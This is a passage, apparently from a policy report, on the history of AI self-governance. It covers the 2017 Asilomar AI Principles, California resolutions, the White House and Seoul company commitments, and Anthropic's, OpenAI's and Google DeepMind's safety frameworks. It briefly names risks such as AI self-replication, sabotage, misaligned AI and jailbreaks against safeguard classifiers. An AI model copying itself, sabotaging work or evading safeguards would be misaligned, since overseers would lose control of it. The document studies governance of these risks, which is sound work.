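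Precision cannot be the whole explanation, because the Ethics Advisory Board proposed the same 14-day limit five years before Warnock and the American government did not adopt it. One difference is that Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority gave ministers a working system to take over, with guidelines and several years of practice, while HEW had closed the only board that could approve a project. But American governments also faced stronger opposition from people who saw embryo research as akin to abortion, and that might have blocked a law whatever the board had done. British scientists also had a reason to want a statute, because they had come close to a total ban in 1985.

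Neither American policy creates a licensing body that covers everyone. The list of approved DNA suppliers comes closest, and if Congress passed one of the bills, a place on the list could become a licence to sell. The review body for dangerous pathogens has no authority over scientists who work without government funding.

The burden each rule imposed explains who asked for a law. The 14-day limit stopped no experiments for a quarter of a century, and calls to move it grew once it did. DNA screening has a moderate cost, which only the firms that already screen pay, so they have asked the government to require it of the rest. A ban may end a virologist's whole line of research. The flu researchers accepted a pause of 60 days, then of a year, and did not ask for anything permanent. The stricter rules came from outside the field, as sceptics about voluntary codes would expect, after laboratory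 accidents and then the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory.

Recombinant DNA does look unusual in one respect. NIH relaxed most of its limits within six years, whereas the government has tightened the rules on DNA orders and dangerous pathogens over a longer period. The kind of risk may explain the difference. NIH learned a good deal about accidents from tests and years of safe use. The newer codes are also meant to prevent deliberate harm, and years without an attack are much weaker evidence about whether one is coming.

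## The Asilomar AI Principles and the resolutions that endorsed them, 2017–2024

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a three-day conference on AI at Asilomar. AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers attended. They agreed on 23 principles covering research, ethics and longer-term risks.

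The venue and the name recalled the biologists' meeting of 1975, which had become the standard example of scientists restraining their own field. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) does not mention that meeting, but it gives a motive the biologists shared, a sense that people developing a technology have a responsibility to shape it. Berke, Herzog and colleagues used the name again in June 2026 for *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, which came out of a conference held at Asilomar that April.

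The 1975 and 2017 Asilomar meetings had less in common than their shared name suggests. The biologists in 1975 had paused particular experiments and had to decide how to resume them, and an NIH committee met straight afterwards to turn their conclusions into rules. The AI researchers in 2017 had not paused any work, and no funder was waiting to adopt their principles.

### How FLI drafted the principles

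FLI wanted to identify the AI community's shared vision for the technology, if there was one. Its staff read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed views on how to manage it, and condensed the overlapping ones into draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the participants on each version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

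Such a high threshold favours general wording, because slightly more than a tenth of the participants can block any sentence. Principle 19 advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", and two signatories read it differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was close, since he worried more about job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville read it as a reason to prepare for AI of the greatest possible capability.

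Anyone can sign the principles on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The early signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. FLI also advertised endorsements from research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, but they signed as individuals and did not commit their companies. By June 2023 the list had 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) still displays the same total of 5,720, so the list seems to have stopped growing.

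### Six principles as clauses

The table puts the first three of the five questions to six of the principles.

| Principle | Who must act? | When? | What must they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Failure transparency | Not stated | Once an AI system has caused harm | Make it possible to find out why |
| 10. Value alignment | Designers, by implication | During design, with effect throughout operation | Assure that the system's goals and behaviour match human values |
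| 16. Human control | "Humans" | Before delegating a decision, by implication | Choose whether and how to delegate it |
| 18. AI arms race | Not stated | Not stated | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| 21. Risks | Not stated | Not stated | Plan for risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Not stated | When a system is designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could escalate rapidly | Apply "strict safety and control measures" |

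For all six principles, the answers to the other two questions are that nobody checks compliance and that a breach has no consequences. Of the 23 principles, only principle 8 mentions a checker, "a competent human authority" that should be able to audit the explanations of AI systems used in court decisions, but it doesn't specify which authority.

To enforce principle 7, a regulator would have to know who must keep records, which records they must keep, and how full an explanation has to be. Some American states later passed incident reporting laws that require a report to an authority by a deadline, which is easier to check. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow" because they deal only with harm and court decisions, and because people will be unable to perceive much of what advanced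 AI does.

Principle 10 does not specify which human values count or who selects them, as an opinion article in Mind Matters (2021) objected. It also gives no test for whether a system's behaviour "can be assured". Principle 16 is hard to break, because a manager who hands every decision to software has still chosen to delegate, which is all the principle requires.

Under principle 18, an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Only governments can carry this out, but the principle is not addressed to them. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the principles, said at the time that the world's militaries were already in such a race. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

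Principle 21 is the closest to the central idea of 1975, that precautions should match the estimated risk. But the biologists described four levels of containment, so a laboratory could tell whether it had the right equipment. Principle 21 has no levels and leaves developers to estimate the risk themselves. If one company put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another put it at one in ten, they could take very different precautions and both claim to have complied.

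Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, has the most specific subject of the six, and a 2026 proposal in California would cap such self-improvement. Like principle 21, it uses "must" where the other four use "should". NIH made a similar change to its draft guidelines in 1976, but it also named the people who had to obey. A legislator who wanted to enact principle 22 would first have to define self-improvement. The principle does not make clear, for example, whether it covers a company whose engineers use one model to write code for the next. The legislator would then have to name the responsible developer, list the control measures and appoint an inspector.

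### California's resolution of 2018

In April 2018, California State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced ACR 215, the resolution that Marchant cited. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors in a legislature of 120 members. The Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against.

The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 principles. In it, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. The resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of it to Kiley.

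Kiley said endorsing the principles would help reinforce California's competitive edge in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote "historic" but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

ACR 215 could not make law because it was a concurrent resolution. California's constitution lets the legislature make law only by statute, and enact a statute only by passing a bill, as Micheli explains in *Does a Legislative Resolution Prevail Over a Statute?* (2022). Under the legislature's joint rules, a concurrent resolution does not count as a bill for this purpose. It needs one formal reading in each house, while a bill needs three, and it does not go to the governor.

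The legislature can use a concurrent resolution to state its position, request action or settle its internal business. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* cites one that recognised Infrastructure Week in 2019. Micheli found only one exception to the rule that statutes prevail over resolutions. If the two conflict over the legislature's own closed sessions, the later one prevails. That exception would not let a resolution impose a duty on an AI company.

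A legislator could still cite the endorsement when proposing a bill, and an official drafting policy could point to it as the legislature's stated view.

### What happened to ACR 96

In June 2023 Assembly member Hoover reintroduced the resolution as ACR 96, with an updated count of signatures. The committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) calls it "virtually identical" to ACR 215 and notes that the principles are not legally binding. On 14 August the Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to 0.

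The margin is weak evidence of how strongly members felt. They passed ACR 96 on the consent calendar, which is for measures that drew no opposition in committee, and no organisation had registered a position for or against it. Proposals that year with practical consequences fared worse. By July, appropriations committees, which examine what a bill would cost, had held back a bill to regulate automated decision tools and another to create a state office of AI.

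Sources conflict on whether California adopted ACR 96, but the official record indicates that it failed. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 30 November 2024 includes ACR 96 among the measures that the Senate returned "without further action". The Senate had sent it to the Judiciary Committee in August 2023, and it got no further. CalMatters also lists it as failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024.

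According to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, regular sessions end at midnight on 30 November of every even-numbered year. AGORA probably mistook the date the resolution died for the date it passed.

In August 2023, California adopted a different AI resolution, SCR 17, which endorsed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to a human alternative. CalMatters (2023) reproduces a clause in which the legislature also "commits to examining and implementing" those principles in its own legislation. That commitment is firmer than an endorsement, but it is also unenforceable.

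### Influence on later texts

ACR 215 and ACR 96 copied the Asilomar AI Principles word for word, so the principles certainly influenced both resolutions. There is a much weaker case that the Asilomar principles influenced the AI Principles that member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019.

The OECD's five principles are that AI should benefit people widely, respect human rights, be transparent, work safely and have someone accountable for it. The Asilomar list, published two years earlier, contains versions of all five. But so many organisations were writing principles at the time that any two lists were likely to look alike. Jessica Fjeld, who led a study of such documents at Harvard, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that there was "such a convergence around general themes".

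To test whether one document drew on another, unusual clauses are more useful than common ones. The Asilomar list's distinctive principles cover recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the OECD's principles have no equivalents. The OECD's experts may have read the Asilomar list and left those parts out, but the resemblance between the two lists is not enough to show that they used it.

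The OECD's influence on binding law is better documented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, and it lists supplying vocabulary for domestic laws as one of the practical uses of soft law. The borrowed definition helps determine who must obey the Act, but it does not itself impose any duties.

### The survey of AI soft law

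In 2021 Gutierrez and Marchant, both then at Arizona State University, published a survey of AI soft law. They counted 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019, including government strategies, professional standards and company principles, in 64 countries and other geographic areas. Tech Monitor reports that about 90 per cent dated from 2017 to 2019.

The researchers tested each programme against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring they kept their promises, according to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. The finding is more credible because the researchers favour soft law, as that title suggests. Some of the remaining third may also have weak enforcement. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) notes criticism of internal committees and review panels as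 opaque or ineffective.

Governments could also give these programmes some force without a new law by buying AI only from suppliers that followed a code. The code would then bind those suppliers much as the NIH Guidelines bind universities. Yet the word "procurement" appears in only 44 of the 634 programmes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022).

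*Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites Gutierrez and Marchant's 2021 prediction that soft law would dominate AI governance "for the foreseeable future". Soft law may still dominate by number of documents, but the European Union adopted the AI Act only three years later.

### Too vague to implement

Critics of AI principles charged that nobody could implement them and that organisations used them to avoid regulation. The six examples largely confirm the first charge. On the second, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* reports that many organisations with their own AI principles argued strongly for self-regulation, and *Regulatory Markets* notes that technology companies still argued for it in 2019.

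In FLI's defence, it was trying to find out whether AI researchers agreed on anything, and a draft regulation would have been a poor way to do that. FLI presented the list as the start of a discussion and invited people to disagree with it. The list had some success by that standard, since it was useful in 2017 to know that leading researchers would endorse a sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks". But the example of Weld and Yampolskiy shows that researchers can endorse the same sentence while agreeing on little.

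The comparison with 1975 also weakens the complaint that the AI principles lacked enforcement. The biologists' statement had no enforcement either, but NIH could add it because the statement contained specific measures, such as airlocks and a 10-litre limit. The AI principles contained almost no such measures, so even a willing agency could not have made them workable by adding inspections and fines.

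The second charge does not fit FLI well, because FLI later asked for binding rules. In October 2023 it joined a call for AI licensing, and in September 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its best-known letter, from March 2023, still asked for voluntary action, but it was far more precise than the principles. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This request answers the first three of the five questions.

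AJR 6, a California resolution of May 2023, cited the Asilomar AI Principles and urged the federal government to impose a six-month pause on training advanced AI systems. The resolution was only a request, so it could not itself have stopped any training. The Assembly's privacy committee received AJR 6 that month and returned it without action in November 2024. In July 2023, the same committee approved ACR 96, a resolution endorsing the principles, by 10 votes to 0.

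## Company pledges to governments, 2023–2025

In May 2023, two months after FLI called for a pause in a letter, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July the White House announced eight commitments by those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. People from some of these companies had signed the Asilomar AI Principles as individuals, but the companies themselves made the July commitments, at the government's request.

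A company can carry out what it promises, which a researcher signing alone usually cannot. But a company also has a stronger reason to keep the wording vague. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that officials and executives negotiated the commitments without public deliberation or authority from Congress. NIH also issued its 1976 Guidelines without a new statute, but Fredrickson held a public hearing first.

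### The White House commitments of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the companies' commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority had put "Interim" in its name to show that it too was meant to be temporary.

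| Commitment | What the companies promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Have staff and outside experts test major new models before release | Which results would stop a release |
| 2. Sharing information | Join a forum on safety standards; work towards sharing risk information with companies and governments | What to share, and how soon |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Limit access to staff who need it; watch for insider threats; store weights securely | How secure is secure enough |
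| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | How the company must respond |
| 5. Watermarking | Mark AI-made audio and images, and build tools to detect them | Text, and any deadline |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each major model's abilities, limits and safety tests | Findings the company thinks it irresponsible to publish |
| 7. Research on social risks | Support work on bias, privacy and child protection | How much |
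| 8. Social benefits | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | How much |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The tests in the first commitment are known as red-teaming. Testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. The companies agreed to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-replication and social harms such as bias.

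That list is more specific than anything in the Asilomar AI Principles, but none of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model, whatever testers find. The preamble refers to a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but doesn't explain what should happen after a failed test. The companies also did not agree to an inspector or a penalty. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for breaking these public promises, as Marchant suggested in 2019 for such promises generally, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "advance privacy".

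The commitments also covered fewer models than the announcement implied. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Everything the companies were already selling was therefore exempt. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House changed the test for this group to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July 2023 wording, a company well behind the frontier could have signed and taken on few obligations. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

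### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". Biden took that action on 30 October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110. Part of the order rested on the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) describes as a 73-year-old national security law.

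The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intention to. The term refers to powerful general-purpose models that could also be put to dangerous uses. The companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
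- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. These thresholds made the duty much narrower than a White House spokesperson had described. According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, the spokesperson had told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would be enforceable and would apply to all future commercial AI models in the United States.

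The order thus turned the vague promise to work towards sharing risk information with governments into a legal duty. It did less to strengthen the promise to test. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it "has conducted" on biological weapons, hacking, online influence and self-replication, but it did not have to run such tests. Similarly, the order required companies to describe how they protected their model weights but did not set a standard of protection.

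The reports went to the government, so the public could not use them to check whether companies were keeping their promises. Wang and colleagues searched company documents published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that companies were giving the government non-public information about risks. They accepted the evidence for only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed voluntary agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

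President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duty had existed for less than 15 months. Any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order. British ministers had also relied on an existing statute to regulate genetic engineering in 1978, but their regulations outlasted a change of government.

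Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, so they lasted longer than the rule that grew out of them. The White House returned to voluntary oversight in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service. A new White House pledge followed in September.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

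Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul that May. Sixteen companies, including firms from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) traces the idea to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so the governments were asking the rest of the industry to do what these leading companies already did.

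One paragraph of the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, repeats all eight White House commitments in nearly the same words. The new material concerned severe risks. Each company was to:

- assess the risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable;
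- explain how it would keep risks below them;
- set out what it would do if a model reached one.

In the extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. This is the first clause in the AI codes that resembles the 1975 deferral of experiments, and it is stricter than anything in the White House commitments.

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model could give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. Under the White House commitments, the company should have looked for this and should publish what it responsibly can, but it may still release the model. If the model was large enough, Executive Order 14110 also required the company to tell the government. Only the Seoul commitments would require it to compare the finding with a threshold, add safeguards if the risk was too high, and give up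 the model if the safeguards were not enough.

But the company itself sets the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it and decides whether the safeguards work. The text recommends "input from trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate", and says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons. They must explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risk "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that none are. The biologists in 1975 named the experiments they were putting off, which made it easier for a colleague to notice a breach.

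#### Who met the deadline

The companies had until 10 February 2025 to meet their commitments. A tracker by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that six of the original 16 had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology. The highest grade The Midas Project (2025) gave was a B-minus, to Anthropic, and six companies got an F. It listed Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that had not done everything they promised.

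Four more companies joined after the summit. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The table is based on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
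| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing that METR counts | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) are in the bottom row. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also notes this gap.

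The easiest part of the pledge to check was whether a company had published a document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

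Two findings by Stelling and colleagues bear directly on the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which is much weaker than committing not to develop a model. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry. They also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do.

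### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the companies' conduct against the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, such as whether a company had "a robust insider threat detection program". They then searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met and zero for the others. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

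| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 73–83% | OpenAI (83), Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73) |
| 50–67% | Amazon and Meta (67), IBM (53), Nvidia and Salesforce (50) |
| 37–47% | Palantir (47), Cohere (43), Scale AI (40), Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI (37) |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53 per cent. The paper's text puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37 per cent, but its detailed table gives them higher figures, and only those produce the 53 per cent average.

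| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got credit automatically; the eight that had them averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities; five reported safety tests |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Any constructive step could earn a point |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
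| Testing | 35% | Two companies tested for every risk on the list |
| Social benefits | 35% | No company met the promise to help citizens understand AI |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Only a few companies scored at all |

The two averages for model weights differ because of Palantir's score. The abstract gives 17 per cent and includes Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent. On either figure, companies showed less evidence for the commitment on model weights than for any other, although it is one of those that matter most if a model is dangerous.

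Companies did best on pledges that were easy to keep or good for business, such as joining a forum, which any signatory could do, and publicising their models' abilities, which helps sell them. Few could show that they tested for each listed risk or guarded against disloyal staff, both of which are expensive. Sceptics about voluntary codes would expect roughly this pattern, but bounties are an exception. They are fairly cheap and a company gains nothing by hiding them, yet half the signatories showed no sign of offering any.

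A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its word. Companies promised to publish information only in the sixth commitment, and they may have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as those that mostly do not develop models. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received the point for child protection because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse material.

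A larger problem is that the scores cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. They had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so OpenAI might have scored the same 83 per cent if it had not signed.

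### Responsible Care, a test with a comparison group

An older study of the chemical industry examined Responsible Care, a programme created in 1989 by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body. Public opinion of the industry had been falling for years, and in 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

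The codes required companies to take certain steps but set no targets. A firm had to reduce its waste, for instance, but chose how much and how. Each year it assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never had, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

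King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. American law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year, whether or not they belong to a trade body. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They used a regression to predict each plant's emissions for the year from its size and branch of the industry. The gap between actual and predicted emissions showed how clean each plant was for its type, and the change in that gap showed whether it was improving relative to others.

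Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. In a stricter model that controlled for lasting differences between firms, membership had no significant effect, but that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong. King and Lenox concluded that some firms joined for the reputation and did not do the work.

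The evidence from Responsible Care is limited because it covers only one programme. Members may have appeared to pollute more than non-members because they reported their emissions more honestly, and the data did not cover accidents or workers' safety. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it.

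King and Lenox contrasted it with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees credits with making reactors safer. The institute also began as self-regulation, but a government regulator backed it. It twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by outsiders who know what is happening inside the companies.

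The chemical industry moved partway in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

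The White House commitments shared the weaknesses of the original Responsible Care codes, with loosely defined duties, no outside verification and no penalties. These weaknesses don't mean that the commitments failed, since AI companies differ from chemical firms and the most advanced developers scored best. But nobody can repeat King and Lenox's test on the commitments, because it depended on a law that made members and non-members publish the same figures every year. The closest equivalent for AI was the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, but companies reported their figures only to the government, and the duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

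## Company safety frameworks and their revisions, 2023–2026

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a frontier safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities the company tests its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them.

All three frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a harm, such as a biological attack, and sets a capability threshold, which describes how much a model would have to help before that harm became much more likely. Staff test new models to see how close they come to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards or, in the strictest versions, a halt.

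| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Main revisions | October 2024, February 2026 | April 2025 | February and September 2025, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |
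| Main subjects | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, misaligned AI and automated research |

Each company wrote its own framework and can change it without outside approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors.

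The frameworks borrow from older safety engineering. Anthropic loosely modelled its original "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) on the American biosafety levels for laboratories, which are closely related to the four-level scale in the NIH Guidelines. The 2024 revision of its framework also drew on safety cases, which are common in industries such as nuclear power and require the operator to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. A lack of known problems does not count as proof.

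### From test result to decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. Its first threshold for biological weapons covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

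Suppose testers ask two groups of science graduates to plan such a weapon, and the group using a new model does far better. Anthropic's specialists weigh the result alongside other evidence and draft an assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold. The policy does not set a score for crossing it.

If Anthropic decides that the model has crossed the threshold, the model needs at least the ASL-3 protections. The most important are classifiers, separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic can exempt trusted users, such as vetted researchers. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and takes precautions against theft of the model weights.

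Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but there is no automatic halt if a model's protections turn out to be too weak, for example because outsiders find a jailbreak that Anthropic cannot fix. In that case, Anthropic must publish its view of the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Two executives decide whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose.

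In August 2026, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI acted on an inconclusive result, which is a stricter standard than waiting for proof of danger.

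### How Anthropic's clauses changed

| Clause | Versions 1.0 to 2.2, 2023–2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Do not train or deploy | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Weakened |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required of Anthropic | Partly planned by Anthropic, partly recommended to the whole industry | Weakened |
| Regular assessment | Every three months, later six | Risk Report every three to six months | Kept |
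| Goals for better safeguards | Plans published without commitment | Public Roadmap on which Anthropic grades itself | Strengthened |
| Public account of risk | Reports on each model's abilities and safeguards | Report on overall risk, including some unreleased models | Strengthened |
| Outside review | Expert input into assessments | Published review, compulsory in some cases | Strengthened |

Anthropic had been loosening the policy since its first revision. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. That month's revision lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. It also dropped the prespecified tests and the rule that they leave a sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing could not support so exact a figure. Staff now had to argue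 that a model was far enough from each threshold. This may catch dangers that a fixed test would miss, but outsiders can check a fixed test more easily.

The same revision added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also downgraded the threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching that threshold would lead to more tests and preparation, but no longer automatically to stronger safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

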